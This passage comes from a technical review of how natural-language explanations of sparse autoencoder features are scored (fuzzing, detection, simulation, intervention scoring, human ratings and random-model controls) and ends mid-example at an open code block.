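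Human explanations scored no better than those by Claude and Llama 70B on fuzzing, but clearly better on simulation. About three quarters of the human explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.32, compared with about a quarter of each model's. Choosing an explainer by fuzzing score would therefore give no reason to prefer the human, despite the correlation of 0.75 between the two scores.

This comparison covers only 100 features, but it suggests that fuzzing substitutes for simulation better when finding badly explained features than when improving the explainer.

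### Ratings by people

Agreement between scores can't show that the explanations make sense to people, because a language model judges them in both cases. Atkinson and Feucht describe this worry as steganography, where an explanation might help a model predict activations through associations that a human reader wouldn't understand. For this reason, OpenAI checked its simulation scores against human preferences.

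Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well an explanation fitted a given text, on a scale of four grades:

1. The explanation has nothing to do with the text.
2. There is a loose connection between the two.
3. The text contains what the explanation mentions, but the explanation is incomplete.
4. "Explanation describes the activation of the tokens"

The study covered 81 explanations and 700 texts, with an average of eight to nine texts per explanation and a minimum of five. The team averaged the grades for each explanation and compared the averages with the automatic scores. The confidence intervals below are rough estimates based on the number of explanations.

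| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.79 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| Detection | 0.59 | 0.43 to 0.72 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | 0.13 to 0.52 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.50 |

Fuzzing had the highest correlation with human judgement, but 81 explanations are too few to establish that it agrees with people better than simulation does. The gap of 0.09 between their correlations could easily be chance, even after accounting for both being measured on the same explanations. The gap between these two methods and the embedding and surprisal scores is much less likely to be chance. Detection agreed with people about as well as simulation did, but its scores correlate only moderately with simulation scores, so the two probably agree with people about partly different explanations.

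The wording of the rating scale may have favored fuzzing. The lower three grades are about the text, but the top grade is about which tokens activate. For a feature that activates on the names of positions, a rater who follows the wording closely would give "text about American football" a 3, and give a 4 only to an explanation that mentions the positions. Fuzzing and simulation scores also depend on which tokens activate. If the top grade had been worded as, for example, "explanation describes the text well", detection might have agreed best with the human ratings.

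A bigger limitation is that the raters judged whether an explanation fitted a text they could already see, without having to predict anything from the explanation. For example, the feature from earlier sections activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A rater who sees "don't stop taking the tablets" with the explanation "the word 'stop'" has little reason to give it a low grade, and the same is true of every other text that activates the feature. The explanation's fault is visible only on texts where "stop" appears and the feature is inactive. So the ratings mainly reflect whether an explanation covers the activating texts, and give little information about whether it wrongly covers others.

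A more direct test would give people the explanation and have them sort unseen texts, as the language model does in detection. Having people pick the odd text out of a group without seeing an explanation measures the feature itself rather than its description.

Noise in the ratings will also have lowered the correlations. In a similar task in *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers with experience of SAEs independently rated the plausibility of explanations for 40 features, without seeing the automatic scores. Their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.865, and 92.5 per cent were within one point of each other. If the ratings in the EleutherAI study were equally reliable, noise would limit even a perfect score to a correlation of about 0.93, which is well above 0.69. But the features in the 2026 study were chosen to have low, middle and high scores, which makes agreement easier,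 and its raters may well have been more expert.

### Four features on which the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues also discuss four features on which the scores disagree: those for a linking verb, URLs, "plus" and "movement". How the tests work suggests why the scores could differ for each kind of feature.

An explanation that names only a common verb such as "is", without the kind of sentence in which the feature responds to it, tends to score low on detection and high on fuzzing. Its simulation score tends to fall in between, as in the calculation above, where the explanation that fitted half of the non-activating texts still scored 0.81. Explanations of pronoun features may have the same problem. The detection and fuzzing scores differ by 0.20 for a feature that the paper describes as responding to first-, second- and third-person pronouns, but by only 0.07 for a narrower one that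 responds to feminine pronouns and nouns.

URLs could cause the opposite problem. They are easy to recognise and fairly rare in ordinary text, so a scorer can do well on detection by looking for one. The position of the activation is harder to predict, because a tokenizer breaks a URL into many pieces and the feature may be active on only one of them, such as a slash or the ending ".com". Suppose each activating text has a ten-token URL with one active token. If the simulator gives all ten tokens the same high value, the simulation score is only 0.29, even though the simulator has found every URL and marked nothing else. The explanation "URLs" may still be adequate for a reader who doesn't care which part of the address activates the feature.

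The texts for "plus" may have only the word itself in common, since it occurs in sums, product names and lists of benefits. This doesn't hinder fuzzing or simulation, where the model can look for the word. Embedding and surprisal scoring suit topics better than single words, so a low score on either would be weak evidence against the explanation.

"Movement" is a word with a broad meaning, so texts about dancing, migration or traffic are all close to it, whether or not they activate the feature. If the feature responds only to political movements, for example, the embedding model may rank some texts that don't activate it above texts that do. A language model can do better on detection if the explanation specifies the sense, but an explanation that just says "movement" doesn't give the model enough information to identify it.

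Because each score has weaknesses, Paulo and colleagues advise using more than one where possible. They recommend embedding scores for quick rounds of revision, or for roughly separating good explanations from bad ones that need more work. The human ratings support this limited role, since a correlation of 0.32 is high enough for a first sort of many explanations but too low to judge a single one.

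### Simulation as a standard

A high correlation with simulation supports a new measure only if simulation is itself a good measure. EleutherAI wrote that it didn't regard simulation as a "ground-truth" score, and called the comparison a "sanity check" because it expected any reasonable new measure to agree with simulation to some extent. Paulo and colleagues write that there is no consensus on what makes an ideal explanation. They also object that researchers traditionally run simulation only on texts that activate the feature, which ignores how an explanation handles other texts, a weakness detection would share if it agreed perfectly with simulation.

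OpenAI also interpreted its scores narrowly, taking 0.8 or more to mean that, according to GPT-4, the explanation accounted for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". That leaves out weaker activations, where explanations written from the strongest examples tend to fail. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* checked which strings activate a neuron, and separately tested the claim that the neuron plays a causal role in how the model handles the concept in the explanation. Neither simulation nor any of the four scores that need less compute tests that causal claim.

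The correlation of 0.75 is still useful to someone who already trusts simulation and wants a cheaper way to rank features. For everyone else, the human ratings are the better argument for fuzzing. They provide no evidence that fuzzing agrees with people less than simulation does, and fuzzing costs between a fifth and a thirtieth as much on the same model.

Scores can also agree because they are all insensitive to the same fault. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) uses the term *descriptive collision* for one such fault, in which many features share a single explanation. In one published set of annotations, 101 features share the explanation "plural nouns". It may fit each feature's activating texts well and exclude most random ones, so it can score highly for all 101 but give a reader no way to tell them apart. The paper proposes an additional test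 in which a judge compares pairs of texts chosen to separate a feature from others that often activate on the same texts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge finds that the explanation fits the right text better.

EleutherAI had seen the same weakness in July 2024. The team replaced the random non-activating texts in detection with texts that strongly activated the ten most similar features in the SAE, and balanced accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to about chance. The test design probably caused some of this drop, because similar features often activate on the same texts and the team hadn't removed the overlaps. But accuracy rose again as the team took texts from less similar features, as expected if the explanations described a family of features better than any one feature in it.

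## Scoring explanations by intervening on the model

The scores described so far test whether an explanation predicts where a feature is active, not how the feature changes the model's output. Some features are easy to describe only by their effect on the output.

### Features that make sense only by their effects

Paulo and colleagues found such a feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Increasing it makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it share no pattern that simple, and its detection score is only 0.6. The feature tends to be active where the next word is likely to concern reputation, for instance after "The scandal badly damaged the company's". An explainer describing these texts by their content would have to say what makes such words likely, which takes Gemma more than thirty layers to compute.

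EleutherAI had found a similar case in a Pythia model in July 2024. When shown the activating texts, Llama 3 70B described one feature as responding to "various function words and punctuation marks". The list of tokens that the feature promotes began with "her", "she" and "herself", and once Llama had this list, it changed its explanation to mention female pronouns. According to EleutherAI, the true explanation is that the feature promotes gendered pronouns. Detection is a poor test of this explanation because the scorer would have to read a text that may contain no pronoun and guess whether Pythia was about to produce one.

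Paulo and colleagues define an output feature as one whose effect on the model's output is easy to explain in natural language. EleutherAI's post contrasts these with input features, which respond to some pattern in the preceding text. A feature can be both, and the post describes the boundary as blurry.

The 2025 paper gives two reasons for describing features by their effects. As models become more capable, the computation leading to a feature may become too complex to summarise, while the feature's effect on the output may stay simple. Anyone who wants to steer a model, by increasing a feature to change what the model writes, also needs to know what the feature causes.

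### From an effect to a score

Intervention scoring compares two texts that the model writes from the same prompt, one normally and one with the feature increased. If the explanation describes the feature's effect, it should seem more probable after the second text than after the first. The score is the average difference in log-probability:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(\log P(z \mid a_k) - \log P(z \mid b_k)\big).$$

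Here $n$ is the number of prompts, $b_k$ is the text the model writes normally from prompt $k$, $a_k$ is the text it writes from the same prompt with the feature increased, and $P(z \mid \cdot)$ is the probability the scorer gives to the explanation $z$ after reading the text. Suppose the explanation is "reputation", and for one prompt its probability is 0.001 after the normal text and 0.02 after the altered text. That prompt contributes $\log 20 \approx 3$. If a second prompt shows no change, it contributes 0, and the average is 1.5, which means the explanation became about 4.5 times as probable on geometric average.

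To choose prompts, Paulo and colleagues first discarded features that were active on fewer than 200 of their 10 million tokens. For each remaining feature, they ranked the activating texts by activation strength and drew eight 64-token texts from each fifth, 40 in all. They cut each text off after the first token on which the feature was active, so the feature was active only on the last token of the prompt. They gave ten of these prompts to the explainer and used the other 30 for scoring.

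For each of ten prompts, the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, gets a list of the next tokens whose probability rose most when the team increased the feature. It is not given the text that the model writes during the intervention. In one solved example, the prompt is "Given 4x is less than 10," and the probability of "4" rises by 0.11 and that of "10" by 0.04. The sample answer is "numbers".

For scoring, Gemma continues each of the other 30 prompts for up to eight tokens, once normally and once with a constant added to the feature at the last prompt token and every token after it. The scorer is the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers preferred because its probabilities are better calibrated. The scorer's prompt contains several passages, each followed by a sentence such as "The above passage contains an amplified amount of 'Asia'". The researchers then measure the probability the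 scorer gives the explanation in the same position after the new passage.

Subtracting the result for text generated without the intervention matters because every prompt comes from a text that activates the feature. Gemma may well write about reputation after many of the "reputation" feature's prompts anyway, and the score counts only the increase.

The length of an explanation probably affects its score too. The log-probability of an explanation is a sum over its tokens, so a ten-word explanation has more terms that can change than the single word "numbers". Scores for explanations of very different lengths may therefore not be comparable.

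The average can also hide a lot of variation between prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering had different effects on different inputs, sometimes the opposite of what was intended.

### Holding the strength fixed

A strong enough intervention can make almost any feature look easy to explain. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) describes a feature that activates on the word "primary". Increasing it had no meaningful effect on the text until the increase was very large, when the model began to repeat "school". A scorer would assign a very high probability to "school" as an explanation of that text, but mainly because the intervention had broken the model.

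Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal predictions and its altered ones. If $p(t)$ is the normal probability that the next token is $t$, and $q(t)$ is its probability during the intervention, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}.$$

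It is zero if the intervention changes nothing, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. The strength of an intervention is the average of this quantity over the prompts.

For example, suppose that words about reputation normally have a total probability of 1 per cent, and that the intervention raises this while leaving all other words in the same proportions to one another:

| Probability of a reputation word | KL divergence |
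|---|---|
| 1% (no intervention) | 0 |
| 30% | 0.31 |
| 90% | 2.22 |

At 90 per cent, nearly every new word would be about reputation, so the same explanation of the same feature would score much higher than at 30 per cent. If the team had tested one feature at a divergence of 0.31 and another at 2.22, the difference in scores would mostly reflect how strongly they had intervened on each feature.

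The team searched for a separate amount to add to each feature, because the same increase changes the model's output far more for some features than for others. They repeatedly narrowed the range of amounts to bring the divergence within 10 per cent of a target. This sometimes failed, because a larger increase doesn't always produce a larger divergence.

Equal divergence still doesn't guarantee an equal effect on the words of interest. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, examined this with interventions meant to change a model's choice between "is" and "are". They computed the activations of a fixed group of SAE features in two ways, and rescaled the second intervention to match the strength of the first. The first intervention produced the intended answer on 175 of 304 inputs to Llama 3.1 8B. When they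 matched the overall size of the change to the model's activations, the second intervention failed on 11 of those 175 inputs and succeeded on one other. When they matched KL divergence, the two interventions agreed on every input.

On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself" in Gemma 2 2B, however, matching the size of the change separately at each token gave closer agreement (an average gap of 0.012 logits) than matching KL divergence (0.047). A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. The sample is small, but the result shows that a ranking of features by intervention score could change if researchers held something other than KL divergence fixed.

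### Results in Gemma 2 9B

Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with two baselines. One was an SAE with 131,072 random directions, 50 of them active on each token. If any large enough change to the model's activations produced text with a recognisable theme, explanations of these random features would score well too. The other baseline kept the real features but shuffled their explanations within each layer. Shuffled explanations would also score well if they were so vague that almost any altered text made them more probable.

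In layer 32, real features with their own explanations scored higher than either baseline. The gap between real and random features was larger for stronger interventions. This is good evidence that, at least on average, the score reflects something specific to the feature and its explanation.

Scores were higher in later layers, which the team attributes to those layers being closer to the output. Random features scored badly even in those layers, so closeness to the output isn't enough for a high score. Early layers had low scores throughout. An early feature may still have an important effect, but dozens of layers process it before the model produces a word, and eight new tokens may be too few to reveal that effect.

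The team also plotted each feature's intervention score against its fuzzing score, which depends on whether a scorer can use the explanation to recognise correctly marked tokens. In layer 32 the two scores were slightly negatively correlated, so features with low fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were a little easier to explain. Paulo and colleagues had expected some features to score badly on fuzzing because they are better described by their effects than by their inputs.

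The two scores in this comparison are for different explanations of the same feature. The pipeline generated one from activating texts for the fuzzing test, and Llama 3.1 8B generated the other from promoted tokens for the intervention test. The result is therefore that some features are hard to explain from their activating texts but have effects that are easy to explain. A researcher who discarded every feature with a low fuzzing score would lose these features.

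But the correlation doesn't show that explanations with high fuzzing scores are bad at predicting effects, because the team didn't put the same explanation through both tests. A slight correlation in one layer also doesn't support a general rule that input features and output features are separate kinds. There was little correlation in the early layers, where all intervention scores were low. There was also little in layer 41, the last layer, and the team couldn't explain why.

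### Do explanations from activating texts predict effects?

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang and colleagues, had already audited OpenAI's neuron explanations in 2023, with discouraging results. It first checked activations for 300 neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. Of the test strings that fitted an explanation, 64 per cent activated the neuron, and the explanation covered only 50 per cent of the strings that activated it. Within this group, the correlation between simulation score and accuracy was −0.1, so a higher score didn't mean a more accurate explanation.

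The causal test swaps a neuron's activation between two prompts. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron encodes the year, replacing its activation on the second prompt with its activation on the first should change the answer to 2001. Huang and colleagues built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked the neurons in a layer by how well an explanation naming that concept had scored, then swapped the activations of the highest-ranked neurons.

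On most tasks, this changed the answer about as often as swapping the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The exception was numbers, where it did somewhat better than chance. The team found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer as it should.

Part of this failure is due to neurons, since a model may spread a concept over hundreds of them. But the explanations worked badly even for choosing among neurons. The team got far better results by ranking the neurons directly by how strongly they activated on relevant tokens and how weakly on others. In the first layer, the top fifth of neurons in this ranking accounted for 80 per cent of the causal effect. Although the ranking had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves, its success suggests that activations contain useful information about a neuron's causal role, much of which was missing from the explanations.

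The results for SAE features are more encouraging. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used the same test of effects to compare explanations from activating texts with explanations from promoted tokens, a comparison that the fuzzing correlation does not provide. They increased a feature while the model continued three open-ended prompts such as "I think", at four strengths set by KL divergence, and did the same for two other features chosen at random. GPT-4o mini then read the explanation and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it best, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

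For SAE features on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the success rates were as follows, each with a margin of about 2 percentage points:

| Basis of the explanation | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 49.2% |
| Tokens closest to the feature's output direction | 56.5% |
| Tokens whose scores changed most during an intervention | 54.9% |

Explanations from activating texts predict effects better than chance but less well than the other two kinds. Assuming the judge guesses whenever an explanation doesn't help, explanations from activating texts helped with about 24 per cent of features, and those based on the output direction helped with about 35 per cent. So even explanations designed to describe effects fail for most features on this test.

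The ranking reverses when the test is about inputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model write five sentences meant to fit each explanation and five meant not to, then checked whether the first set activated the feature more strongly on average. For neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, explanations based on activating texts passed 85.6 per cent of the time, compared with 71.2 per cent for those based on the output direction.

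Combining both kinds of evidence worked best, and for Gemma it improved results by 6 to 10 per cent over the best single method on both tests. In 2024 EleutherAI had found no significant benefit from showing the explainer the promoted tokens, but it had tested this with detection and fuzzing, which don't measure how well an explanation describes a feature's effects. That probably explains only part of the difference, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found a gain on the input test.

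One of their examples shows why a feature may need both descriptions. The feature is active mainly on text about business and competition, and increasing its activation promotes the concept of war. Together, the descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

A pipeline like delphi can also use output-based explanations to describe features that never activate in its text sample, because the direction-based method needs no activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used such descriptions to find inputs that activated some supposedly dead features in Gemma.

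A feature's effect on the model's output matters more for steering than what activates the feature. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* gives each feature separate input and output scores, and finds that features with high output scores are more likely to steer the model successfully. The "primary" feature had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005.

### Effects that don't show in the next few words

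Intervention scoring can detect an effect only if the effect changes the text in a recognisable way. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) used the model's weights to estimate how many features promote a coherent group of tokens and to look for features with other functions.

Liu and Deng first computed which tokens each feature's output direction promotes. A feature passed if its top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its influence was concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24 per cent of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend on the thresholds, which they set at the median values for a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so at most half of that layer's features could pass.

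Their interventions give stronger evidence that the classification is meaningful. They set a feature to zero on the text that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of its top token. They paired each passing feature with a failing one that was active at the same position and had an output direction of similar length. The passing feature had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the failing feature. Even a change of 0.8 logits changes a token's odds by more than a factor of two.

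In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features that passed rose from almost zero in the first layers to over half in the last. This fits the rise in intervention scores that Paulo and colleagues found in Gemma. But in Gemma, the share was also high in the first layers, where intervention scores are low. This is probably because Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. An early feature that represents the word "cold" in the input will also point towards "cold" as an output, even if later layers use the feature for something else.

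Liu and Deng also found features that influence attention, the mechanism by which a model moves information from one token position to another. Some affect what a position attends to, and others affect how much attention a position receives from later ones. Setting a feature of the first kind to zero changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as setting a comparable feature to zero, depending on the experiment. For features of the second kind, the median was 9 to 37 times as much. A feature of either kind can have a precise function without promoting any particular group of words, so a low intervention score doesn't mean it does nothing or has no good explanation.

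### When a feature's input and output differ in meaning

Since a language model predicts what comes next, we should expect many features to respond to one thing and promote another. *From Input to Output* (September 2026) used an AI agent called DAFI to measure how often this happens. The agent writes separate explanations of what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are connected. It tests and revises these explanations for up to ten rounds.

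DAFI examined 250 features from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. For 215 of them, both the input and output explanations passed their tests. An input explanation passed if at least 80 per cent of the prompts written to fit it activated the feature and at least 80 per cent of closely related prompts outside its scope did not. An output explanation had to cover enough of the tokens that the feature promoted, with a penalty for covering tokens that the feature suppressed.

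The researchers sorted the 215 features with help from a language model:

| Relation between input and output | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same core concept | 29.3% | Construction materials; promotes "mortar" and "limestone" |
| Different but connected concepts | 63.7% | Tourism; promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | The word "progress"; promotes "whilst" and "enquiry" |

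The input and output therefore differed in meaning for 70.7 per cent of the features, but an explanation from activating texts can still be a fair guide to the output when the two are related. "Tourism", for example, describes a feature that promotes holiday destinations, and a judge who had to match the explanation to one of three texts, as in the experiment by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, would probably choose correctly. Other pairs in the middle group are just as close, such as trucks and "freight", or program eligibility and "apply". A few are much further apart. One feature responds to "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel".

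The percentage depends on how the researchers distinguished the same concept from a connected one. They counted stone and mortar as the same concept as construction materials, but Kauai as a different concept from tourism, and another team could reasonably have decided otherwise. The 7 per cent with no established connection is the better estimate of how often the input does not help predict the output, though it covers only features whose input and output DAFI could both explain well.

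DAFI's output explanations scored 66.7 per cent on 100 features, compared with 27.8 per cent for the intervention-based method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The comparison favours DAFI because it revised its explanations in response to the same score. DAFI used about 758,000 tokens per feature, more than 40 times as many as a detection test on 100 texts. At that rate, explaining the 5.5 million features of the larger Gemma 2 9B SAEs would take about 4 trillion tokens.

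## Controls with random features, shuffled explanations and rules that ignore the explanation

Paulo and colleagues ran random baselines for the tests on text as well as for interventions. On fuzzing, where chance is 0.5, explanations of the trained SAE's features score 0.76. If the scorer gets a random explanation instead of the right one, the score falls to about 0.51. Explanations of features from an untrained, randomly initialised SAE score about 0.55.

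The random explanation leaves the texts and marked tokens unchanged, so a score of 0.51 makes it unlikely that the scorer can pick out the activating texts without help from the explanation. However, a scorer may also get 0.5 by rejecting every text because the explanation fits none of them. The same scorer might still use other clues to settle doubtful cases when the explanation fits some of the texts, and this control would not detect that.

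The random SAE uses the same language model, text and prompts, but its features respond to random directions in the model's activations. These features score only 0.05 above chance, compared with 0.26 for trained features. If the explainer could find a usable description for any set of 40 texts, the random features would score well too.

Neither baseline can show whether the features reflect anything the language model learned. Testing this requires a comparison with an untrained model.

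### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, made this comparison with EleutherAI's Pythia models. Like Gemma and Llama, these are transformers, the standard type of network for language models. The team trained SAEs on models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

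- the ordinary trained model;
- a model with random weights, drawn with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
- a model with random weights that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input;
- the model as it was before training;
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector for every token each time it occurred.

They then explained and scored 100 features per SAE with EleutherAI's pipeline, using Llama 3.1 70B. In the largest model, the fuzzing results for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Detection results showed a similar pattern in the smaller models. With only 100 features per SAE, a difference of up to about 0.04 could go unnoticed if the scores vary as much as they did in EleutherAI's experiments.

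An SAE trained on a random transformer does well, while a random SAE on a trained transformer does not, probably because the random transformer still receives meaningful input. The token "stop" enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers always transform that vector in the same way. An SAE trained to reconstruct the resulting activations from a few active features can do well by giving common tokens their own features. "The word 'stop'" is then a correct explanation, and the scorer can easily apply it. A random SAE has not learned this structure, so each of its features responds to whatever happens to lie in its direction.

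A simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Suppose the input is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol\epsilon$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a list of mostly zero feature values, the columns of $D$ are the features' directions and $\boldsymbol\epsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol\epsilon.$$

The directions have changed, but $\mathbf{z}$ is the same and just as sparse, so an SAE may still be able to find it. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, even when the inputs are noise. They couldn't say whether structure in the language or structure added by the network matters more. Token identity seems essential, since scores in the control fell almost to chance when tokens no longer had consistent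 vectors.

To check whether the trained and random models had different kinds of features, the team measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$. It is 0 bits for a feature that activates on one token and 2 bits for one that activates equally on four. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract patterns. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way, but the fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

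### How damaging is this?

Two earlier studies found the opposite. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues think model size explains this, because random versions of their smallest model also scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that language is a special case because a rare word usually goes with a rare concept, so sparse structure in the input already has meaning. They add that a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

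They also raise the main objection to reading their result too broadly, writing that they do not claim SAEs find nothing more in trained transformers than in random ones. A random network performs a simple computation when it passes on the identity of its tokens, and an SAE may describe that computation faithfully.

A high score for "the word 'stop'" seems correct if the feature really activates on "stop", even if the network is untrained. The explanation is still useful for predicting when that feature is active. But a high *average* score is not evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, and comparing two SAE designs by their average scores may just favor the one with more single-token features.

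### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. In their SAEs the encoder determines when each feature is active, and a separate decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions:

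| Version | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | trained | random and fixed |
| Soft-frozen decoder | trained | trained, but within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting point |
| Frozen encoder | random and fixed, except for the activation thresholds | trained |

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per SAE. GPT-4o mini explained 200 features of each SAE from up to 15 strongly activating texts per feature, then judged 50 activating and 50 random texts for each, as in detection. With 160 features active per token, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average and the soft-frozen one 0.88. Only about 30 per cent of the frozen-encoder features scored above 0.7.

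The soft-frozen SAE's design helps explain why 0.88 is so close to 0.90. Detection depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines, and this SAE's encoder is fully trained. The restriction on its decoder is also fairly loose. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the random starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to it, training can move the feature to $0.8\mathbf{v} + 0.6\mathbf{u}$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with $\mathbf{u}$. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The feature can therefore get much closer to a chosen target than a random direction would, but cannot match it.

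The frozen encoder is the better control for scores on text, because it fixes what each feature responds to before training. It is also the most similar to EleutherAI's random SAE, and the two results are compatible. If 30 per cent of the features averaged 0.8 and the rest were at chance, the overall average would be 0.59. Random guessing on 100 texts would almost never reach 0.7, so the high scores aren't luck. On average, each feature is active on only about one token in 460. A random direction's highest values may often come from a few words that lie close to it, and an explainer can describe those words.

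The partly random SAEs also did well on other benchmarks. When Korznikov and colleagues used single features to classify texts by topic, sentiment or language, the frozen-decoder SAE and the trained one both scored 0.70 in one setting. They suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

They also tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Three of the designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 per cent. An SAE can therefore rebuild its input fairly well from the wrong features, so the team wants tests that a partly random SAE would fail. They present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, "not a verdict against SAEs".

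*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats random SAE parts and random language models as checks on different sources of apparent interpretability. According to the survey, a claim about what a feature means also needs an explanation that distinguishes the feature from similar ones.

### Negatives from similar features

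Large SAEs often have several features for variations on one concept. These features tend to have similar decoder directions, so finding pairs with high cosine similarity takes little compute and identifies features that are likely to be confused. EleutherAI chose negatives this way in the July 2024 experiment described earlier. Detection fell to about chance, but some of the negatives probably also activated the original feature.

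A short calculation suggests that this overlap can't be the whole explanation. Suppose the scorer accepts 80 per cent of the texts that activate a feature, and half of the supposed negatives also activate it. The scorer will accept 80 per cent of that half, and each of these correct answers will count as an error. But balanced accuracy falls to 0.5 only if the scorer also accepts 80 per cent of the real negatives. Unless nearly all the supposed negatives activated the feature, the explanations must have done little to help the scorer reject the real ones.

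In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, Jordan McCann studies the same problem by examining the explanations. McCann reanalysed 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that Marks and colleagues had labelled by hand. There were only 235 different short labels, and 82.1 per cent of the features shared theirs with at least one other. Identifying one feature among 722 takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits. A label supplies 6.65 bits on average, and the remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features.

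The 82.1 per cent figure probably overstates the problem for a typical SAE. The fifteen most common labels all concern grammatical number or gender, such as "plural nouns", "promotes singular verbs" and "she", so the collection covers a narrow range of features. The labels average three words, while some of delphi's explanations are much longer. Many of the matches are also between features in different places. The 101 features labelled "plural nouns" come from 18 places in two models, and someone who looks up a feature already knows which SAE it belongs to. But there are also clear cases within a single SAE, including ten features labelled "she".

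McCann expects automatic explanations to be at least as ambiguous, because explainers see fewer examples and detection doesn't reward them for telling features apart. The paper doesn't test this. Explanations written by a model might rarely match word for word even when they mean the same thing, and a count of identical labels would miss those cases.

The paper proposes a test in which a scorer compares pairs of texts. Each text activates only one of two similar features, which avoids the overlap in EleutherAI's experiment. An explanation that fits both features equally well should score about 0.5. With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, the scorer judges 64 texts, fewer than the 100 in a typical detection test. McCann did not run the test.

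The paper also suggests dividing a detection score by the number of features that share the explanation. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. The adjustment needs no new judgements, but an explainer could avoid the penalty by adding an irrelevant word to each explanation.

### A rule that looks only at the marks

The controls so far replace the features, the explanation or the negatives. Chen instead replaced the scorer with simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the text's wording, and found that these rules can classify almost every text correctly. The main data are 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Most runs have 20 activating and five non-activating texts, far fewer than the 200 in Neuronpedia's description of the score. The language models that scored these runs averaged a balanced accuracy of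 0.838. A rule that classifies a text as activating whenever its middle token is marked reached 0.979.

The rule works because of how the pipeline crops and marks the texts. Neuronpedia cuts each activating text to 17 tokens around the token with the highest activation, which puts that token in ninth place in 91.3 per cent of cases. The pipeline then marks every token with at least 30 per cent of the text's highest activation, and this always includes the highest one. In the negatives it marks random positions, but it resets the random number generator before each draw, so it picks the same positions every time. With X for a marked token, four texts for one feature might look like this (the positions in the negatives are invented):

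```
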